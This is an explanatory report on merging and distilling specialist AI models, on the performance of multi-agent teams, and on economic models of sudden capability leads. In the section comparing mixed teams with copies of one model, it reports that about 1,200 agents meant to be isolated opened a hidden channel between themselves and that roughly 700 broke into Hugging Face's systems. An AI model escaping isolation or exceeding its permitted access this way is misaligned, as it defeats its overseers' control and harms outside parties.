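Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to get some of the benefits of distillation at nearly the price of merging. They took two specialists, one in maths and one in coding, both built from Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each specialist answered 256 training problems. They discarded the bad answers, had each specialist reread its good ones, and recorded the inputs that reached each layer of the model. Then, for each layer, they chose the weights W that minimised:

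sum over specialists of the average ‖W × input − specialist's weights × input‖²

The new layer should produce the maths specialist's output on inputs from maths answers and the coding specialist's output on inputs from code. The problem has an exact solution, so finding the layer takes a few GPU-hours per specialist and no training.

The combined model's performance depended heavily on which answers were used. A few of the maths specialist's answers repeated the same text until they hit the length limit, and these made up a large share of all the words. The combined model did no better on AIME 2025 than one made by adding task vectors until these answers were removed, after which it matched the maths specialist when both ran at the same numerical precision.

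The combined model is more convenient than two specialists but scored slightly worse than using each in its own field. It averaged 61.1% over five maths tests and two coding tests, compared with 62.8% when the maths specialist is used for maths and the coding specialist for code. The combined model did beat each specialist's average over all seven tests (59.8% for the maths specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist), but those averages include tests from the other's field.

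### Agents and robots

Merging is less reliable for agents, because one badly formatted command can end a task. In *ARM*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged three specialist agents: one for customer service, one for office software, and one for both web shopping and computer administration. Averaging agents built on Qwen3 raised the office score from the best specialist's 37.5% to 49.8%, but averaging agents built on the older Qwen2.5 lowered it from 40.0% to 4.8%.

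Their own method tries several merges and keeps the one whose internal activity most resembles the specialists'. It then copies selected neurons (small groups of weights) from the specialists, avoiding any that other tasks depend on. With Qwen3, the merged model averaged 44.6% over six tests, against 44.2% for the best specialist on each test. But on customer service it scored 28.5%, against the specialist's 43.8%.

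With Qwen2.5, the method's lead over the specialists looks bigger, at 45.7% to 41.2%. But two of the six tests covered tasks that none of the three specialists had trained for, and all three did worse than the original model on both. If the original model's score is used on every test where it beats the specialists, the 41.2% rises to 45.6%, which cuts the lead to 0.1 percentage points. Much of the apparent gain from merging was ability that the specialists had lost in training.

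The best case for a generalist that outperforms its specialists comes from robotics. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, combined two planners of 9 billion weights, one for a tabletop robot arm and one for a mobile kitchen robot. A planner looks at camera images and calls tools, such as one that locates an object, while separate software moves the motors. They tested every method in simulation:

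| Method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Two separate specialists | 56.9 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.9 |
| Mixed training | 56.1 |
| Imitating the specialists' successful attempts | 52.2 |
| Averaging the weights | 47.3 |
| Adding the full task vectors (λ = 1) | 24.2 |

The distilled planner narrowly beat the specialists on both robots. On the kitchen robot, it succeeded only five more times in 250 attempts. One round of training earlier, its average success rate was 55.1%, below the specialists' average, so it is safer to conclude that one planner can match two specialists than that it can beat them.

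Its advantage over mixed training is more convincing on long tabletop tasks, where it scored 41.5% against 28.5% for mixed training. If a robot gets nine steps right and then drops the cup, a single reward at the end counts the whole attempt as a failure. A teacher that scores every token can still give high scores to the first nine steps.

Merging probably did so badly here because a full course of imitation and reinforcement learning had moved the robot specialists' weights far from those of their base model. In Yang, Fan and colleagues' maths and coding specialists, reinforcement learning had changed each weight by only about the smallest amount its 16-bit format can represent.

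*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) addresses this problem by combining two of the routes. It merges the specialists to get a better starting point, then distils them into the merged model, concentrating on questions that they can answer and it can't. With six specialists that worked with both images and text, the resulting model recovered 97.0% of their average improvement, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges before distilling, using five specialists built from a 30-billion-weight model.

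### Which released models use specialists?

Several companies have released models trained by distillation from specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a separate expert for each field, including maths, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each expert learned from examples and then by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then distilled the experts into a single model, using on-policy distillation with the reverse KL divergence. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of expert teachers at more than ten. It also describes MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose training can mix the teachers' scores with rewards for correct results, so the student can be rewarded for doing better than its teachers.

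*Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialists with the correctness checks switched off. The makers of Solar Open 2 combined twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each. These were too large to fit on the AI chips together, so the training system kept one there at a time and loaded the others from ordinary memory as needed.

*To Mix or To Merge* lists models that used mixed training instead, such as Qwen3 and the earlier DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used specialists for its later model, perhaps as much for organisational reasons as for performance, since separate teams can improve their own specialists without waiting for each other. Rivals can read these companies' reports, so knowing how to consolidate specialists is unlikely to give anyone much of a lead.

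### Does the generalist gain new abilities?

Some combined models beat a specialist in its own field, as one made by mixed training did in maths. But they mostly seem to be more reliable at problems the base model could already solve some of the time. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw this on AIME with mixed training, and Wu and colleagues later found the same for all three routes. Given 32 attempts at each problem, Wu and colleagues' smaller base model did as well as the combined models.

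The problem-by-problem results in *To Mix or To Merge* look similar. On one AIME 2025 problem, the maths specialist succeeded in 5% of attempts and the mixed model in 55%. On another, the specialist succeeded in 81% and the mixed model in 58%. There were two problems that the specialist never solved in 64 attempts. The mixed model solved one of them once and never solved the other.

Yang, Fan and colleagues give a more striking example, a geometry problem about the height of a cave. Their combined model solved it in three of four attempts, while the maths specialist failed all four. The specialist made a wrong assumption and began to repeat itself. The combined model avoided this failure, which is useful, but it didn't solve the problem by combining maths and coding.

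A sudden lead depends more on whether a combined model can do tasks that need two skills at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested three pairs of skills: coding with agent work, maths with long documents, and coding with long documents. They distilled each pair into Qwen3-8B from separate teachers. The student improved on average at the individual skills, but on tasks needing both it scored 18% to 24% below the better teacher. For coding and long documents, it improved on all three tests of the separate skills but did no better than before on tasks that combined them.

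The teachers in that experiment were stronger models from elsewhere, so it is unsurprising that a smaller student fell short of them. It is harder to explain why the student did not improve on its own starting point. A company that tested only the separate skills would have thought the combination had worked.

The same experiments are a reason for caution about figures like "97% recovered". When Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled maths skills, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems. But on harder competitions, the students did worse than the model they had started from. Using better teachers and broader training problems together removed this loss.

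Training one model on two specialists' jobs can produce an ability that neither specialist has, but merging the specialists may not. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One specialist had learned to classify that activity, and another to answer questions about the hidden instructions behind it. The test was to extract a secret word that the observed model had learned to conceal, a task neither specialist was trained to do. Neither specialist got more than 9.5% right. A model trained on both jobs got 23.7%, while the merged models got between 6.2% and 12.6%.

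The reason is that joint training changed the weights in ways that neither specialist's training did, and no choice of λ could supply those changes. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the mixture of the two specialists' task vectors closest to the jointly trained model's task vector. For Qwen3-8B, the best mixture accounted for only 37% of that vector. If this holds more widely, owning a biology specialist and a coding specialist is not a substitute for training one model on both subjects. However, the test was narrow, and Zhou and Rodolà merged small add-on sets of weights rather than whole models.

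*Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, gives a counterexample. It describes merging an English-language maths model with versions of Mistral-7B tuned for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. The merged models solved school maths problems in those languages with 10% to 20% higher accuracy than either of the models they were made from. The task required both maths and the language, and each original model supplied one of these skills.

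*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also gives examples of questions that merged models answered correctly but a maths expert, a coding expert and a much larger model all got wrong. But the examples were selected, and a question counted as solved if any merged model in a group got it right.

Merging can therefore combine two skills on tasks like doing familiar maths in another language. None of these experiments produced a combined model that far outperformed its specialists. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the largest gain over a specialist in its own field was about seven points, on a maths competition.

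### Where consolidation stops working

Weight merging works only if the specialists share a base model. If two companies train models from different random starting points, the thousandth weight in one doesn't correspond to the thousandth weight in the other, and adding them together produces nonsense. So a company can't buy a rival's specialist with a different base model and merge it with its own. Teams within one company that chose different base models would also have to start again or use another method.

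Distillation is less strict, since the teacher can be larger than the student. But the standard version compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so both models need to divide text into the same tokens. The company also needs access to the teacher's probabilities.

The head-to-head comparisons used models of 4 to 9 billion weights, so their results may not hold for larger ones. Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that companies can distil specialists at a much larger scale, but the evidence comes from companies describing their own training methods, not from controlled comparisons. The *Model Merging* thesis describes merging specialists as highly relevant to open models and less relevant to the largest general ones.

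Most of the tests also come from fields where a program can check the answer. Distillation needs a specialist to imitate but not a checker, so in principle it could also consolidate skills such as medical diagnosis or designing experiments. The difficulty is training a good specialist in such a field and then testing whether the student model has learned the specialist's skills.

AlphaFold is even harder to combine with a language model, because it produces the positions of atoms rather than tokens, so the two share no list of tokens over which to calculate a reverse KL divergence. Its weights are also arranged differently, so there is no task vector to add. Google DeepMind could try to teach Gemini to write out protein structures as text, but that would mean training a new protein model. It would be simpler to let Gemini call AlphaFold as a tool, as in Hassabis's example, and train Gemini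 to use it well. Liu and colleagues did much the same when they trained a planner and left the robots' motor software unchanged.

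## Do teams of different AI agents outperform their best member?

Gemini calling AlphaFold is a small case of orchestration, because neither system's weights change. A team of agents can outperform its best member if the agents can work in parallel or if one has a skill the others lack. If each step depends on the one before, a team often does much worse than a single agent. The most famous team result of 2026, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, came from copies of one very strong model, so it is weak evidence that combining different specialists helps.

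### A research problem split among five agents

Suppose a company wants to know which of 200 mutations would help a plastic-digesting enzyme survive higher temperatures. A team of agents might work like this:

1. A coordinator, which is a general language model, breaks the question into tasks and writes instructions for the other agents.
2. A literature agent finds published measurements of the enzyme's stability.
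3. A domain model, trained on proteins, predicts how each mutation would change the stability.
4. A coding agent writes a program that combines the predictions with the measurements and ranks the 200 mutations.
5. A checker reruns the program, looks up some of the measurements and writes the recommendation.

The team doesn't need general models that are good at protein physics or a protein model that can read papers, but mistakes can enter whenever one agent hands work to another. The coordinator may omit the requirement that the enzyme must still digest plastic, so the team picks a mutation that makes it very stable but unable to do so. The literature agent may summarise ten papers in one table and leave out that the laboratories worked at different acidity levels. Some protein models use negative numbers for greater stability and others use positive ones. If the coding agent uses the wrong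 convention, it ranks the most harmful mutations first, and a checker that only reruns the program will get the same wrong list.

Small error rates add up. If the coordinator and the three working agents each do their part correctly 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. If the checker catches half of the bad results and sends the work back once, the team succeeds 77% of the time, which is still worse than a single agent that does the whole job correctly 80% of the time. A checker that caught every bad result would raise the team's success rate to 88%.

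### The patchwork hypothesis

The patchwork AGI hypothesis, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, is the idea that general ability may first appear as a patchwork of agents. It is based on the unevenness of current models, which can answer PhD-level questions and then make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. If different agents fail at different things, a network that sends each task to an agent that is good at it can do more than any of its members. The network also gets around the limits of a single model, such as how much text it can consider at once or which tools it can use.

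Economics may also favour teams of different agents. Running the most powerful model on every task is expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which gives developers a reason to build specialists. Common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect agents and tools from different companies. A team of agents also has some advantages over a human organisation. Its members can exchange information very quickly, and a coordinator can deal with each of them directly rather than through layers of managers.

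The coordinator is the most important part of the hypothesis for a sudden lead. A network's agents might already be able to do nearly every step of most office jobs, while its coordinator keeps choosing the wrong agent or losing track of the work. With a much better coordinator, the network would suddenly be able to do many more jobs, although no individual agent had improved. Tomašev and colleagues think the transition could be sudden in this way. They also think a network might do without a coordinator, with agents finding each other and buying the skills they need. People might not notice at first that the network had become generally capable, because they usually test one model at a time.

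A forerunner of this idea is Comprehensive AI Services, a model of the future that Eric Drexler published in 2019. According to Tomašev and colleagues' summary, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent. One service might translate contracts and another design circuit boards. The collection becomes general as it covers more of what people want done.

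Neither account requires one company to own all the agents. Coordinating an agent requires information about what it can do, how to send it work and what it costs, but not access to its weights or training data. A company could buy literature searches from one supplier and protein predictions from another, and its competitors could buy them too. A better coordinator would therefore give its owner a lead only if the owner kept it private, or if competitors couldn't use some of the necessary agents.

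Tomašev and colleagues support the hypothesis mainly with economic arguments and comparisons with human firms and markets. The comparison with firms depends on the assumption that agents can work together well, which experiments can test.

### One agent or several, on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of agent work, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the second, the agents debated as equals. The third combined debate with a coordinator. In the fourth, the agents worked in isolation and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps in total.

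The table gives average success rates in per cent, for single agents and two of the four kinds of team.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

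Financial analysis is easy to split into separate tasks. One agent could study the news while a second read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't search widely enough.

Teams of agents do badly at crafting in Minecraft, a building game, when they split up the task. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. The coordinated team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another. Neither job needed its own agent, because the recipe took only one search and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did useful work, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

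On the financial task, the coordinator's team gained 28 points over a single agent, but isolated agents gained about 20 without communicating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from searching more widely rather than from cooperation. Some may also have come from doing more work, because Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps, not the number the agents took. By their measure, using a coordinator increased the computation needed for a task by an average of 285%.

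Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (34.7% against 31.8%) and office tasks (66.4% against 62.9%). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. The results for software and command-line work come from only 20 problems per model and arrangement, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also give a rule for when to add agents. Leaving out smaller terms, their statistical model gives:

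effect of a larger team = 0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's score

The score is in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at a score of 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%, and above that point more agents should make things worse. This makes sense in principle, since an agent that usually succeeds leaves a team little to improve, while the agents still have to coordinate. But the exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. Two of the six tasks also don't fit the pattern. Debate helped with office tasks, where single agents already had a success rate of 63%, and a coordinator hurt performance on command-line work, where their success rate was 34%.

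### How often do teams fail?

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use an economic model of firms that treats coordination as a separate skill from competence. They argue that AI agents still coordinate badly, citing Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The enzyme team could fail in all three ways. Its coordinator might leave out a requirement, two agents might use opposite signs, and the checker might miss the mistake.

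A team's high failure rate doesn't show that a single agent would have done better. In Kim and colleagues' tests, single agents failed on 37% to 68% of tasks, depending on the type of work.

Imas and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' finding that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues estimated this figure from records of the agents' work. It measures the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

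All these results may be partly out of date, because many early teams were ordinary models with elaborate instructions rather than models trained to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would start to train agents for cooperation, and OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, says that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and lost focus when messages arrived, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer teams may lose less to coordination.

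### Different models or copies of the best one?

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, each team consisted of copies of one model. A team of different models might do better because its members would make different mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) defend this view in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, using a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The theorem gives conditions under which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places, while in a diverse group one member can often continue where another has stopped.

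Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that diverse groups take longer to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A team of identical agents might have dropped that explanation after the 1954 study.

However, Hong and Page's problem solvers can always tell which of two solutions is better. Without that ability, adding weaker models can make a team worse. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, two others answer 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote would get only 79% right. If the team could recognise a correct answer whenever at least one model gave it, it would get 98% right. In mathematics, a proof checker comes close to giving a team this ability. The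 enzyme team would have to test its answers by making the mutated enzymes in a laboratory and heating them.

A team made up of copies of one strong model has no weaker members, but the copies tend to share the same mistakes. An incident during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 is a warning of this risk. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. They built up shared false beliefs about how the tests worked, as Imas and colleagues describe, and did not correct them over 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no assigned coordinator, so the incident also supports Tomašev and colleagues' view that agents can organise themselves.

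The simplest mixed team sends each question to the right specialist. With questions divided this way, Yang, Fan and colleagues' maths and coding specialists averaged three points more than the maths specialist did alone on all the tests. The specialists don't need to cooperate to achieve this gain, because every question belongs to one field or the other. The enzyme problem needs several skills at once, so success on separate maths and coding questions is weak evidence of how a team would handle it.

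A fair test of whether different skills help a team requires three systems with the same computing budget: a mixed team, a team of copies of its best member, and that member working alone for longer. Comparing the mixed team with one quick attempt by its best member would be unfair, because a model often does better with several attempts. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research by Smit and others in which debating agents did not reliably beat a single model that answered repeatedly and chose its most common answer.

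### More speed or more ability?

Large teams of copies are faster than a single copy. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown said that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running many agents at once gets more thinking done in the same time, though he said it is less efficient than one long run because no single agent has all the information.

Economists describe this loss of efficiency with a number called λ (lambda):

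work done per hour ∝ (number of agents)^λ

If λ is 1, a hundred agents do a hundred times as much useful work as one. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would do only 10 to 25 times as much useful work as one, at about a hundred times the cost.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also show diminishing returns. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes that extra agents mostly add speed, and that on harder problems their benefit shrinks quickly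 and may disappear. He says there is less experimental data than he would like.

Understanding AI reports one experiment with the opposite result. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley gave single agents plenty of time and computing power, but teams still scored higher on some tests, and only a team completed one of the tasks. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way. This may be because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent working alone on a very long task loses track of its earlier work, while each member of a team can concentrate on one part. The experiment covered only a few tasks, but if the result holds more widely, a company with a better way of running teams could do things that its rivals could not do by running their agents for longer.

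### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. TechSpot estimates that the computing probably cost millions of dollars.

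All 10,000 agents in the run used the same internal model, rather than separate specialists in mathematics, physics and coding. OpenAI described this model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. Other systems played only supporting roles. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected useful ideas from the different groups, and Astra spent another 17 hours converting the finished proof into a form a computer could check.

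Searching in parallel clearly helped. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. It then passed the best ideas between groups, including to the group that later found the proof. The agents therefore had some of the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, but it came from their instructions, not from different training. People also helped coordinate the agents by choosing which problems to attack and moving agents between them.

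The agents seem to have worked alone most of the time. On average, the group sent one message for every 48,000 tokens it wrote, and each agent sent about three messages an hour. They evidently did not need to talk often, though a single message can matter a great deal if it contains the right idea.

A much smaller team had already solved a related problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also break down. After that result, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. During the work, it also switched them to a further-trained version of the model. With these changes and no comparison run using fewer agents or a weaker model, nobody can say exactly how much the size of the team contributed.

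Brown thinks using many agents contributed very little. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in his interview with Patel, and he gave most of the credit to the strength of the model. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He works on teams of agents himself, so he has no obvious reason to play them down.

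His percentage is hard to interpret, however, because the result may have needed both the model and the team. At the same speed, one agent would have taken about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens, but it would have needed fewer because a large team duplicates a lot of work. If Ord's λ applied to this model and a team this large, which is a big assumption, 10,000 agents would do as much useful work as 100 to 630 perfectly efficient ones. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years. The team mattered a great deal for getting the proof in four days, even if the model could eventually have found it alone.

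A weaker model might not have found the proof with any number of agents, and according to Brown, this is the more important limit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used the same broad approach to solve closely related problems in about a month with the help of a language model. Their work suggests that a strong model and a good idea could get close to this result without 10,000 agents.

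## Does adding the last missing skill cause a jump?

Adding the last missing skill causes a jump only if the skill arrives suddenly, or if the system's work is worth little until its quality passes some threshold. Otherwise even a very large improvement is gradual. People also tend to do whatever the AI can't do yet, so the last skill usually replaces a person rather than filling a gap. This mostly changes cost and speed, though the change in speed could be dramatic.

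Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better coordinator might suddenly make a network of agents generally capable. This is one version of the argument for a jump, with coordination as the last missing skill.

### A chain with one weak step

Suppose a company wants its AI systems to develop battery materials without human help. The work takes ten steps, from reading the literature to making samples with a laboratory robot, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If failures at different steps are unrelated, then:

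chance of success = reliability of step 1 × reliability of step 2 × … × reliability of step 10

Suppose nine of the steps each work 99% of the time, but the AI handles the robot correctly only 10% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 9% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.10). Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this to only 10%, while raising the robot step to 90% would raise it to 82%. The robot step is the bottleneck, the weakest necessary skill that limits the whole system.

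The better a company's other skills are, the more it gains from the missing one. If a rival's other nine steps each work 70% of the time, the same improvement in robot handling raises its success rate from 0.4% to 3.6%, a gain of about three points, compared with 73 for the first company. Economists call skills like these complements, and they are the best theoretical reason to expect a sudden lead, because a company could spend years building nine excellent systems and gain little, then pull far ahead when it adds a tenth.

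In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas traces this way of thinking to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Economists call it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas thinks most real jobs are like this, so doing most of a job well isn't enough.

But the chain doesn't produce a jump by itself. If the AI gets better at handling the robot a little at a time, the chain improves at almost the same pace:

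| Reliability of the robot step | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the whole chain | 9% | 27% | 46% | 64% | 82% |

If the robot step takes four years to go from 10% to 90%, the chain takes four years to go from 9% to 82%. A jump needs something more, such as a single release that takes the robot step from 10% to 90%, or customers who refuse to run the chain unattended unless it works at least 80% of the time. With such customers, the company sells nothing when the robot step is at 87% and can sell the whole system at 88%.

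Long tasks make the curve steeper. Suppose a job uses the weak skill 50 times in a row, and the error rate on each use starts at 8% and halves every year. The chance of finishing the job without a mistake rises from 2% in the first year to 13%, 36%, 61% and then 78% in the following years. Somebody who tested the system only in the first and fourth years would report a leap from 2% to 61%, while yearly tests would show fast but fairly steady progress.

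### How far one skill can make up for another

In many jobs, strength in one skill partly makes up for weakness in another. A good programmer can write a simulation to avoid some laboratory work, for instance. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity formula, which for two skills is:

output = [(skill 1^ρ + skill 2^ρ) ÷ 2]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one skill can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), expresses this as roughly the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two skills when their relative price changes by 1%. When ρ is 1, output is the ordinary average of the two skills, so strength in one can offset any weakness in the other. As ρ becomes more negative, output approaches the level of the weaker skill.

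| ρ | Elasticity | Skills 9 and 1 | Skills 90 and 1 | Skills 9 and 2 | Skills 9 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 5 | 45.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 9 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 9 |
| minus infinity (as a limit) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

With ρ at −1, making the strong skill ten times better adds only 0.2 to output, while doubling the weak one adds 1.5. A laboratory that keeps improving its maths model while its agents can't operate a computer reliably would likewise gain little.

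The same formula is also evidence against a jump at the end. With ρ at −1 and the strong skill at 9, raising the weak skill from 1 to 2 adds about 1.5 to output, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only about 0.5. Most of the gain comes while the weak skill is still poor, and little is left by the time it matches the strong one.

Nobody has measured ρ for the skills that matter most here, such as mathematics, coding and laboratory work in AI-run research. The value of ρ probably differs from task to task.

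### The coder and the writer

Imas and colleagues set ρ to −1 in their model of firms. They imagine a coder with a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1, and a writer with the reverse. Each scores 1.8 alone. Together, their skills average 5 in both coding and writing, so the pair scores 5. These scores measure output per person before any gains from dividing up the work, so the pair's advantage doesn't come from having twice as many people.

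Two coders who team up still score 1.8 each, because their average skills are 9 and 1, and a thousand coders would do no better. Similarly, if an AI model can't plan experiments, running a million copies of it doesn't add that skill.

Under the model, a company therefore has a reason to own different specialists, and a team can beat a stronger individual. For example, a generalist that scores 4 on both skills would beat the coder or the writer alone but lose to the pair. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and in their model it can keep human teams competitive with an AI that is better than the average person.

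However, the score of 5 assumes that the pair's skills combine by averaging. Real teams of agents often lose much of the benefit when they hand work to each other. The jump from 1.8 to 5 also happens only when the coder and the writer start working together, which they would have done much earlier if the coder could always have hired a writer.

### The coordination threshold

In Imas and colleagues' model, coordination determines how well a firm works as it grows. Their main example uses this formula:

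output per agent = competence × e^(1.75 × m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here m is the number of agents, c is their average coordination, and competence is the score from the coder-and-writer example. The middle part is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last part is the net effect of working with more colleagues. As the firm grows, this effect shrinks if c is below 1 and increases if c is above 1.

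Below the threshold, each firm has a best size:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six agents. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per agent keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts output per agent by about 36% if coordination is 0.9, but raises it by about 61% if coordination is 1.1. Better competence doesn't change the best size, because it raises output by the same proportion in small and large firms.

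In a very large market, an industry below the threshold expands by adding more firms of limited size. Once it crosses the threshold, one giant AI firm can produce more cheaply than several smaller ones, so nearly all production moves to it. Small markets can still support smaller firms because a giant firm would have nobody to sell its extra output to. Imas and colleagues conclude that an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark.

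This is the clearest example of smooth progress producing a sudden result, but Imas and colleagues repeatedly stress that it is a model, not a forecast. They say regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over. The change is perfectly sharp only when the market is infinitely large.

In the model, every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, and every active firm just breaks even. The giant firm wins because large firms have become more efficient, not because it has a secret AI, and it makes no extra profit that it could use to move further ahead. So the model explains how production could become concentrated, but it doesn't show that the laboratory with the most specialists would be in charge.

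Today's AI seems to be well below the threshold, because c corresponds roughly to Ord's λ, which was between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents. Imas and colleagues add that this understates the value of large teams, because it ignores the benefit of finishing sooner.

### When people supply the missing skill

The battery example assumed that AI had to do all ten steps. A real company would ask a technician to run the robot. If the technician gets that step right 95% of the time, the chain already succeeds 87% of the time. When the AI reaches 90% and takes over, the chain's success rate falls to 82%. The company therefore never sees a jump from 9% to 82%, though it may still switch to the AI because it is cheaper.

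AI Impacts makes this reply to what it calls the "uneven skills" argument. According to that argument, a machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, and by the time it has learned its worst skill, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might notice bicycles much better than human drivers do, so bicycle safety might jump when the cars become common.

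AI Impacts answers that new kinds of system often replace old ones, apparently without causing many large jumps. A machine also rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't cause a sudden improvement in navigation. Similarly, a company with no protein model can use another's, and a company whose agents plan badly can have a scientist do the planning. Either company gets much of the benefit of combining skills before it owns them all.

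AI Impacts concedes one exception. A person can borrow a computer's knowledge of the roads but not its speed. Suppose each of the nine AI steps in the battery example takes one minute, while the technician takes eight hours. One run takes 489 minutes. If the AI gradually takes over the technician's work, doing it 480 times as fast, the time falls like this:

| Share of the technician's work done by AI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
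|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per run | 489 | 250 | 58 | 15 | 10 |

Automating the first half of the technician's work doubles the speed, while automating the final tenth makes the process almost six times faster. If the AI learned that final tenth in one release, there would be a real jump in the company's speed, even though the AI's success rate hardly changed.

Slow physical processes limit this effect. If each battery sample needs another eight hours of testing that nobody can hurry, removing the technician only doubles the speed. The potential for a jump is greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as mathematics and programming, and smaller in biology and engineering.

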